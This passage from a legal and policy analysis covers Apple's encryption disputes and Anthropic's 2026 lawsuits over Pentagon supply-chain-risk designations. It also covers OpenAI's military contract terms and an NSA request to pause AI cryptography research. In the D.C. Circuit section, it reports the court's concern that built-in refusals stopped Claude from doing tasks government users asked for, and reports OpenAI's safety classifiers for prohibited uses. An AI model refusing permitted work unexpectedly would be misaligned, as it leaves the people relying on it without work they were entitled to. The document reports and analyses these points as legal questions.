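In the leading case, *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court required a phone company to help the FBI install a device that recorded the numbers a suspect dialed. The Court considered whether the company was "so far removed from the underlying controversy" that a judge could not compel its help, whether the order was unreasonably burdensome, and whether the FBI needed the company's help. New York Telephone was a regulated utility, it used such devices in its own business, and the FBI would pay it.

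Apple argued that none of the conditions for compelling its help were met. It said its only connection with the crime was having sold the phone. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to create and test the software, and it expected many more requests. The Manhattan district attorney alone had 175 locked Apple devices. Apple also said the government had not shown that it had asked its own agencies, such as the NSA, for help.

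Apple's best argument was probably that a judge could not use the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789, to impose duties that Congress had declined to impose. A 1994 law requires phone carriers to make wiretapping possible, but it does not require them to decrypt messages when they lack the key, and it does not let law enforcement dictate the design of equipment. Congress had considered broader duties but had not enacted them. The Justice Department answered that the 1994 law did not address Apple's situation, so it left the kind of gap that the All Writs Act exists to fill.

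Apple also made two constitutional arguments. It relied on *Bernstein* and similar cases to argue that making it write and sign code it considered dangerous would compel speech, and it said that conscripting its engineers would deny it due process. Prosecutors replied that the order covered a single phone and that Apple was protecting its marketing. In a footnote citing the Lavabit ruling, they suggested that they could demand Apple's source code and signing key instead, though they had thought Apple would find this "less palatable".

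### A ruling in New York and none in California

On February 29, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein rejected a similar request in a Brooklyn drug case. He held that an order does not agree with the principles of law if it gives the government a power that Congress has considered and not granted. He added that Apple would also win under the *New York Telephone* factors. The Brooklyn demand was milder because the phone ran older software, and Apple could extract the data without writing anything new, as it had in at least 70 earlier cases by the government's count. The ruling is more helpful to Apple for that reason, since a judge who refused the easier request would presumably have refused the harder one. But a magistrate judge's opinion does not bind other courts.

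On March 21, the day before the hearing in California, the Justice Department asked for a delay because an outside party had shown the FBI another way into Farook's phone. A week later it said the method had worked and withdrew its demand. In April it dropped its appeal in Brooklyn after someone supplied the passcode to the phone in that case. No higher court ruled on whether the All Writs Act can make a company write software to defeat its own security.

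In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that poor communication inside the FBI had delayed the search for outside help. One vendor was already about 90 percent of the way to a solution when the bureau's experts began asking vendors for help. The government had told the court that it could not get into the phone without Apple. Officials believed this at the time, but they had not looked hard enough for alternatives. The FBI got the data without Apple writing the software.

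### Apple and the United Kingdom

Apple could decrypt the online backups it gave the FBI in 2016 because it held the keys. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys for most online data only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if a court orders it to.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is more specific than the All Writs Act. It lets ministers issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations, and the company may not reveal the notice. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had given Apple such a notice, covering encrypted data from customers worldwide. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British customers that month.

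American officials objected strongly, and President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain then issued a narrower one covering only its own users, and that Apple returned to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, to challenge it. Privacy International and three other claimants had filed a separate complaint in March 2025 (Privacy International, *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*).

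The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled on the two challenges together on November 19, 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). It publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's claim that even confirming this would damage national security. Officials had apparently already briefed newspapers about the notice, so criminals and foreign spies learned little from the confirmation. The tribunal agreed to keep the notice's contents secret for now and did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

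Apple questions whether the Act can be used to control what security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. A government spokesperson told Martin that decisions affecting public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is close to Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives", but Britain has a better claim to democratic authority than Hegseth did, because Parliament passed a law allowing such notices. Secrecy weakens that claim, since voters could not judge a use of the law that ministers refused to admit for almost two years.

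In the meantime, new customers in Britain cannot turn the feature on. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off themselves, because Apple lacks the keys to do it for them, but by late November Apple had not set a deadline.

### Victories in court and in practice

Apple is the only one of these companies to have won a ruling on its main legal argument, and only from the magistrate judge in Brooklyn. It did not have to help unlock Farook's phone because the FBI found another way in, and U.S. government pressure seems to have done more than any court to end Britain's worldwide demand. Yahoo and Lavabit both lost in court, after which Yahoo complied and Lavabit closed. Qwest apparently kept refusing while Nacchio was in charge, but nobody established whether the refusal was lawful.

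Yahoo and Lavabit already had the messages or keys the government wanted, so a judge only had to order them to hand those over. Apple had a stronger case in 2016 because it would have had to create something new, and the statute was vague about whether a court could order that. In Britain, where the law expressly allows the government to require a capability, not having the keys has protected Apple much less. British customers have already lost the feature, though no court has yet decided whether the notice is lawful.

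### The 2026 request to pause cryptography research

In 2026 the NSA again became worried about cryptography research outside its control, this time at AI companies. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks began in the summer, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research.

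Accounts of what happened next conflict. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

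In a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement neither announced nor denied a pause.

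These restrictions keep existing discoveries secret but don't require the companies to stop looking for more. The statement defended that research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read this as resistance to limits on American companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded more accommodating on a podcast the next day. He said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine who sees such work and when.

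Secrecy has drawbacks for everyone who depends on the affected systems. Neither the companies nor the government has named the weakened standards or said how serious the damage is, and Johnson noted that increasingly dire speculation filled the gap. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They said they would move their own systems by mid-2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses. American and British authorities have set a general target of early 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The companies' earlier deadline suggests that they expect the danger to grow.

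The NSA is also considering lasting rules. Reuters' sources said these might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Some foreign cryptographers might also lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

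Mandatory rules would probably be challenged in court. If officials could block publication after their first look, the system would resemble the licensing that Bernstein challenged, and the Justice Department's 1978 advice would count against it. The government could reply that a working attack on the encryption that banks use is far more dangerous than Snuffle was, and a judge might accept a narrow restriction on publishing such a finding.

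Yahoo could challenge its orders before a judge, though only in secret, but a company that voluntarily pauses at the government's informal request has no order to challenge. Neither Reuters nor Axios reported that the government had threatened the companies with a penalty, but the companies had all seen the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, designate Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

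## Government power to exclude a company that refuses

A government that cannot or does not want to compel a company can stop buying from it. In the Anthropic litigation, the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered a security risk. The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had gone further and punished Anthropic.

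### Losing a customer and losing a market

An agency that no longer wants a supplier can let the contract run out, terminate it or choose a competitor. If the agency considers the supplier irresponsible, it can suspend or debar the company from federal work, under rules that give the company notice and a chance to respond. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change vendors, so these ordinary methods would probably have ended the relationship. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observes that the Pentagon did not end it that way.

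The government instead combined three measures. Trump banned federal agencies, even those with no role in national security, from using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned contractors from dealing with the company, and the government formally designated it under both Section 3252 and FASCSA.

Hegseth's ban threatened much more than Anthropic's own Pentagon work. The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost was worth at most $200 million over two years, but many companies that buy Claude also sell to the military and would have had to choose between the two. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients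 by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. These are the company's forecasts, but the government did not rebut them.

### The two exclusion statutes

Congress enacted what became Section 3252 because it worried in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2018, FASCSA gave the heads of federal agencies a similar power with a wider definition of risk.

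| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of defense | The head of the agency |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
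| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the types of purchase affected |
| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Other steps | Consultation with procurement officials, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and an explanation to Congress | A joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs, and an explanation to Congress |
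| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because, as the last row shows, only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under FASCSA. Anthropic brought its other challenges in the federal court in San Francisco, including those to the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors.

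Neither statute expressly covers a supplier that states its conditions openly and keeps to them. The Pentagon had to argue either that such a supplier might sabotage or subvert its systems, or that an open restriction can be a form of manipulation.

### The San Francisco case: retaliation

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked both bans and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she left it free to switch to other providers lawfully. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. On August 27, after a July hearing, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

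Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under binding precedent, a company must show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

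The government argued that a contract negotiation is not speech. Lin rejected this because Amodei had argued in public about what limits should apply to military AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it arises from a contract. She then considered officials' statements, including Hegseth's post attacking Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Both he and Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon, which Lin took to mean public pressure, since the private emails had been respectful. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was being hostile in the press. Officials also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written the risk assessment.

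The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the measures came only after the company refused the contract terms. Lin answered that the two restrictions had also existed for two years without causing any loss of trust. She added that accepting the terms would not have saved Anthropic, because government lawyers now said the company might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. This last point is the weakest part of her reasoning, because Hegseth had told Amodei that the designation would follow if he did not agree, and it is hard to believe that Hegseth would have gone ahead with it if Amodei had agreed.

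Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer. In those cases they use the balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which weighs the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that the test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract and had tried to make an example of Anthropic for other companies. She thought Anthropic would win even if the test applied. At the hearing, she asked a government lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

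### Notice and the ban on contractors

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to use fair procedures before it takes away certain interests. A company has a right to be considered for government contracts, though not to win one. If officials damage a company's reputation and also remove that right, they normally have to tell it why and let it answer first. Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, in which the D.C. Circuit had held nine days earlier that a Chinese sensor maker was entitled to such notice before the Pentagon labeled it a "Chinese military company".

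Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Given notice, Anthropic could easily have explained that it had no access to deployed models. The government noted that Anthropic had 30 days to appeal afterward, but Lin found no urgency that justified designating the company before it could respond. Urgency is hard to believe when the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic also raised that contradiction in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

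The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it and argued instead that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. But he never withdrew the order, and in March a government lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it. Lin treated the order as a final decision because any company that read Hegseth's post would reasonably have thought it had to comply.

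The Justice Department described the Section 3252 designation itself much more narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, its lawyers told the court that Pentagon contractors could still use Claude for other customers. The lawyers said contractors could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

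### Why an open refusal was not sabotage

Michael had written that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252. Lin disagreed. She read "sabotage", "maliciously introduce" and "subvert" as describing covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its position openly for months.

The government also argued that Anthropic's hostility made future sabotage more likely, and that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about security. Lin accepted that she owed deference but found nothing to defer to. She reasoned that many technology vendors could hide something harmful in an update, and the only difference she could find was that Anthropic had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If the secretary could designate any supplier he distrusted, she concluded, the statute's limits would mean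 nothing.

Hegseth had also skipped required procedures. He wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the explanation that the law requires. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who was outside the contract negotiations, but Michael wrote it while conducting them. He said a reorganization had given his office this responsibility, but nobody had changed the regulation.

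Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael finished his assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the danger of future updates. Lin also pointed to Michael's continued negotiations with Anthropic and to the government's later work with the company's Mythos model.

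### The claims Anthropic lost in San Francisco

Citing the steel seizure case, *Youngstown*, Anthropic argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim because a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. Trump's order failed because it punished speech and gave no notice, and Lin did not hold that a president can never order agencies to drop a supplier.

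Anthropic also relied on a law that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. It won on this point against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. It lost against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, that had taken only interim steps. Its claims against the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve and two others failed because Anthropic conceded that those agencies had done nothing to it.

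Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and prohibited the agencies from carrying out the other orders. She refused the government's request to leave the designation in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedures, because she had found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

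Meanwhile, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA designation until the court could rule on the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

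The order decided only whether the designation should stay in force for now, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. But it gave an early sign of how they saw the dispute. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for the designation. Two weeks earlier, Lin had found that the company was likely to prove retaliation for its speech.

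The judges' comparison is open to question. Suspending the designation would have affected which products contractors could include in their work for the Pentagon, which is a smaller intrusion than managing military technology during a war. It would not have forced the Pentagon to use Claude, and Lin's injunction had not done so either.

The judges heard argument on May 19. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and several technology trade groups. The only outside brief supporting the government came from Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In June the Pentagon gave Anthropic its decision on the company's request for reconsideration, and the court combined a second petition with the first.

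### The ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the court's opinion, and Rao joined him. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that the continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by FASCSA. They gave three main reasons:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent some tasks.
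- Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".
- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current military operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

None of these reasons depends on Anthropic wishing the military harm. Section 3252 refers to an adversary, but FASCSA's definition covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. The word "maliciously" in that definition applies only to adding an unwanted function. A company that designs a model to refuse certain tasks has arguably manipulated the design so as to deny a use, even if it acted out of conscience. On this reading, officials can treat an honest supplier as a supply chain risk without proving a bad motive.

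The wording allows that interpretation but does not require it. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and here those items are sabotage, malicious changes and data theft. Almost all software prevents its users from doing something. If every deliberate limit counts as manipulation, the statute covers ordinary safety features and lets the agency choose which ones to object to. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticized the ruling for widening the meaning of supply chain risk.

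The majority worried mostly about reliability. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This fear is more plausible than the remote shutdown Michael first described, because a model can refuse a task without any contact with its maker.

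Anthropic cannot change a model the Pentagon has already installed, but the Pentagon wants new versions as they come out, and Anthropic decides in training what each one will refuse. By the summer, this influence over future models had also become the government's main argument in San Francisco. Lin responded that the Pentagon tests every version and chooses when to install it. Testing may miss some unusual refusals, but that is true of every AI supplier's models, so it does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

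### Why the speech claim failed in Washington

The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion seriously harmed the company, but it held that Anthropic had not proved the advocacy caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this part of the opinion at length.

The argument rests on timing. Anthropic had promoted AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large agreement in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted only after he rejected its terms on February 26. The majority wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's post "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official action is lawful. It also found that the post was mainly about the contract, since Hegseth had repeated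 his demand for access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

Amodei refused the terms in a public statement that also criticized the Pentagon's position, so the timing fits retaliation for either the refusal or the criticism. This makes the timing less conclusive than the majority thought. Other evidence has to decide between the two explanations, and Michael's memorandum supports both. It says that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company became hostile in the press.

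The legal tests for causation also differed, which can decide a case when officials have mixed motives. Lin required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial factor in the government's action, then required the government to prove it would have acted anyway. The majority described causation as something the company must prove.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. FASCSA expressly allows officials to notify a company after excluding it in urgent cases. Lin had held that general references to national security did not establish urgency, even where a statute permits officials to act first.

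Henderson dissented because she concluded that FASCSA did not authorize the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. That was enough for her to side with the company, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. She had joined the refusal of a stay in April, so she was willing to leave the designation in force during a war while the court considered it.

### How both rulings can stand

The government can comply with both rulings. Lin set aside the designation under Section 3252, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under FASCSA. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, neither of which was before the D.C. Circuit. One court could reasonably find that the campaign against Anthropic as a whole was retaliation, even though another found that one part of it had a legitimate basis.

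The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because both designations relied heavily on Michael's four-page memorandum and the courts drew different conclusions from the same events. The majority treated Claude's refusals of government requests as evidence that it might fail the military. Lin attributed the best-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to a problem with the commercial model that Anthropic had helped fix. The majority also described a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation. If Lin examined the same episode, she saw only a question that Anthropic had not acted on.

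The two courts also differed in how they applied the requirement to consider less intrusive measures, which both statutes state in almost the same words. Lin found only a standard sentence asserting that no such measure was available, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion. The difference probably reflects how much each court trusted the Pentagon's judgment about security, since one statute's wider wording about who can pose a risk does not explain it.

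Lin's account of the facts is more detailed and explains better why officials acted as they did. The majority is more convincing on the narrower question of whether the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a model that refuses some tasks. FASCSA may still be the wrong remedy if the Pentagon can buy a different model.

### A contractor that openly refuses one use

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon software that identifies vehicles in satellite images. Its contract forbids using the software to choose targets for an attack, and the company announces this restriction in advance. The Pentagon later asks the company to remove the restriction, and the company refuses.

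Under either ruling, the Pentagon can end the contract and buy from a competitor. Under Lin's reading of Section 3252, it cannot designate the company a supply chain risk for openly setting a condition and refusing to drop it, because that does not make the company a saboteur or an adversary. It could make the designation if officials had evidence that the company planned to make the software secretly misidentify vehicles. With or without such evidence, officials could not order the company's other customers to stop using it.

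Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA, the case for excluding a company depends largely on how it enforces its restriction. If the software refuses to mark targets, the company has designed it to deny a use the Pentagon wants, and the majority's reasoning seems to apply. The case is weaker if the software can mark targets and only the contract forbids it. But the majority also counted uncertainty over Anthropic's contract as a reason for concern, so a company that relies on a contractual restriction could still be excluded. The ruling gives suppliers some reason to put their restrictions in contracts rather than in the product, although the military can more easily ignore a contractual limit.

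The Pentagon would still have to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. That finding should be difficult to make if several competitors sell similar software and the company's own software is not hidden inside other contractors' products.

Suppose the company's chief executive criticizes the Pentagon in a newspaper interview. Lin's approach would require officials to prove that they would have excluded the company without the interview. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, timing would matter a great deal. If the Pentagon had accepted the refusal for months and acted the day after the interview, the company would have a good case even there. If the refusal and the interview came on the same day, the company would probably lose.

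### What remains in force

The Pentagon can currently enforce the FASCSA exclusion. Lin's judgment bars the Pentagon from enforcing the Section 3252 designation or Hegseth's broader ban on contractors, and bars the agencies it covers from carrying out Trump's order. Civilian agencies can therefore choose to use Claude, and Pentagon contractors can use it in unrelated work.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted in March that the FASCSA letter covers only Pentagon purchases. It explained that a standard contract clause applies FASCSA orders to contractors and all their subcontractors, who must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. If an order might affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they have supplied the excluded product. The Pentagon's own staff had to remove Claude "as soon as practical", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic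 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and the 180-day limit ended in early September.

Contractors may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. Their caution is understandable, since the Justice Department's assurances about using Claude to write software concerned Section 3252, not FASCSA. A company with one Pentagon contract and many other customers may decide that keeping Claude out of a single project is more trouble than dropping it everywhere. A legally narrow exclusion could then have some of the effect of the ban that Lin struck down.

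Both cases may continue. The government's appeal of the March injunction is before the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but the two sides agreed to pause it until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, so it could uphold Lin's finding of retaliation even though the D.C. judges saw only a contract dispute.

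On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. A majority of the court's active judges would have to agree, and granting the request would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment while they considered the case. The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a way to rule for Anthropic without deciding why Hegseth acted.

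## How well company ethics hold as a check on the state

Anthropic went through two lawsuits without agreeing to the two uses it had ruled out, but by early October 2026 the Pentagon had stopped using its tools and moved to other models, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre. How much the refusal limited the government depended mainly on what other companies would supply.

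### What a refusal costs the government

Suppose one company's model, used without restrictions, is worth 100 to the military each year, and the next best model, made by a rival, is worth 80. If the first company refuses to sell, the military loses about 20 a year. If the rival's model improves to 95, the loss falls to 5. If it reaches 100, the military loses only the effort of switching.

Anthropic was willing to sell its model to the military, but with two uses excluded. If the unrestricted model is worth 100 to the military and the excluded uses account for 10 of that, the restricted model is worth 90. The military should then accept the restrictions if the best unrestricted rival is worth 80, but switch if that rival is worth 95. A company can therefore hold a government to a restriction only while its lead over the best unrestricted rival is larger than the value the government puts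 on the excluded uses.

Switching costs give the company some extra time. If moving to the rival worth 95 a year costs 8, the military gets only 87 in the first year, less than the 90 it would get from the restricted model. By the end of the second year it has received 182 in total, compared with 180 from the restricted model, and the difference grows by 5 every year after that.

This makes the Pentagon's behavior slightly puzzling. Officials said they had no interest in the excluded uses, which would make the restricted model worth nearly as much to them as an unrestricted one. They may have expected to want those uses later, or cared strongly about not letting a supplier set any terms. Michael's talk of future drone swarms and Hegseth's attacks on "veto power" suggest both.

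### When several companies refuse

Suppose that companies A, B and C have models worth 100, 95 and 90 to the military, which would have to use older software worth 40 if it had none of them.

| Who refuses | Best remaining option | Military's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | A (100) | 0 |
| A alone | B (95) | 5 |
| A and B | C (90) | 10 |
| A, B and C | Older software (40) | 60 |

A joint refusal is hardest to sustain when it is most effective. In this example, two refusals barely matter, but the third raises the military's loss from 10 to 60. If all three companies refuse, the military would gain 50 by winning over C, the weakest, and more by winning over A or B, so it can afford to offer any of them very good terms. Each company also knows that if another gives in first, its own refusal will achieve little and it will still lose the business.

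The companies could try to make a binding agreement, but competitors who agree to boycott a customer may violate antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. A boycott over ethics might fare better than one over fees, but testing this would be a serious risk for a company.

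### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified work on February 27, within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted the next day, lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's, but OpenAI accepted a clause allowing "all lawful purposes".

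OpenAI said that several safeguards would protect its red lines:

- The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones.
- OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software, including classifiers that look for prohibited uses.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government.
- The contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so by OpenAI's account later changes in the law would not loosen it.
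- OpenAI can end the contract if the government violates it.

If OpenAI's safeguards work as described, the company is better placed to notice a violation than Anthropic was, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. But OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker. The published clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The main Pentagon directive on such weapons is internal policy, not a statute, as Brianna Rosen of Oxford University points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. Cloud hosting does not fully prevent such use either, because a weapon with a data link could take instructions from a model running elsewhere.

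According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the first version of the surveillance clause covered only "private information", so it did not rule out using personal data bought from brokers. Amodei had made the same objection to current law. The Intercept (2026) reported that Altman announced stricter terms after widespread criticism. The new language, dated March 2, prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired data, but leaves room to argue about what counts as deliberate. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement, but neither of the added clauses OpenAI published contains that promise.

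Anthropic's refusal probably helped produce the March changes, because it drew attention to commercial data and gave critics something to compare OpenAI's terms with. If so, the refusal influenced what OpenAI had to ask for, even though the Pentagon found a substitute supplier.

Outsiders cannot check how much OpenAI obtained, because neither side has published the full contract. The Intercept got parts of it through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The February 27 amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

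Another document in the release describes models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted that hours later. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. If OpenAI's account is right, the company won a significant concession in private, and the public learned of it only because the Pentagon released the wrong document.

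### The other suppliers

The Pentagon found more than one substitute for Claude. By the end of May 1, it had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Not all eight are replacements for Claude, because several mainly provide cloud computing or chips.

Even less is known about these companies' terms than about OpenAI's. None of the xAI or Google documents that The Intercept received has an oversight section, but the outlet was still waiting for those on the companies' classified work. Senator Warren complained in a July letter to the Pentagon, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

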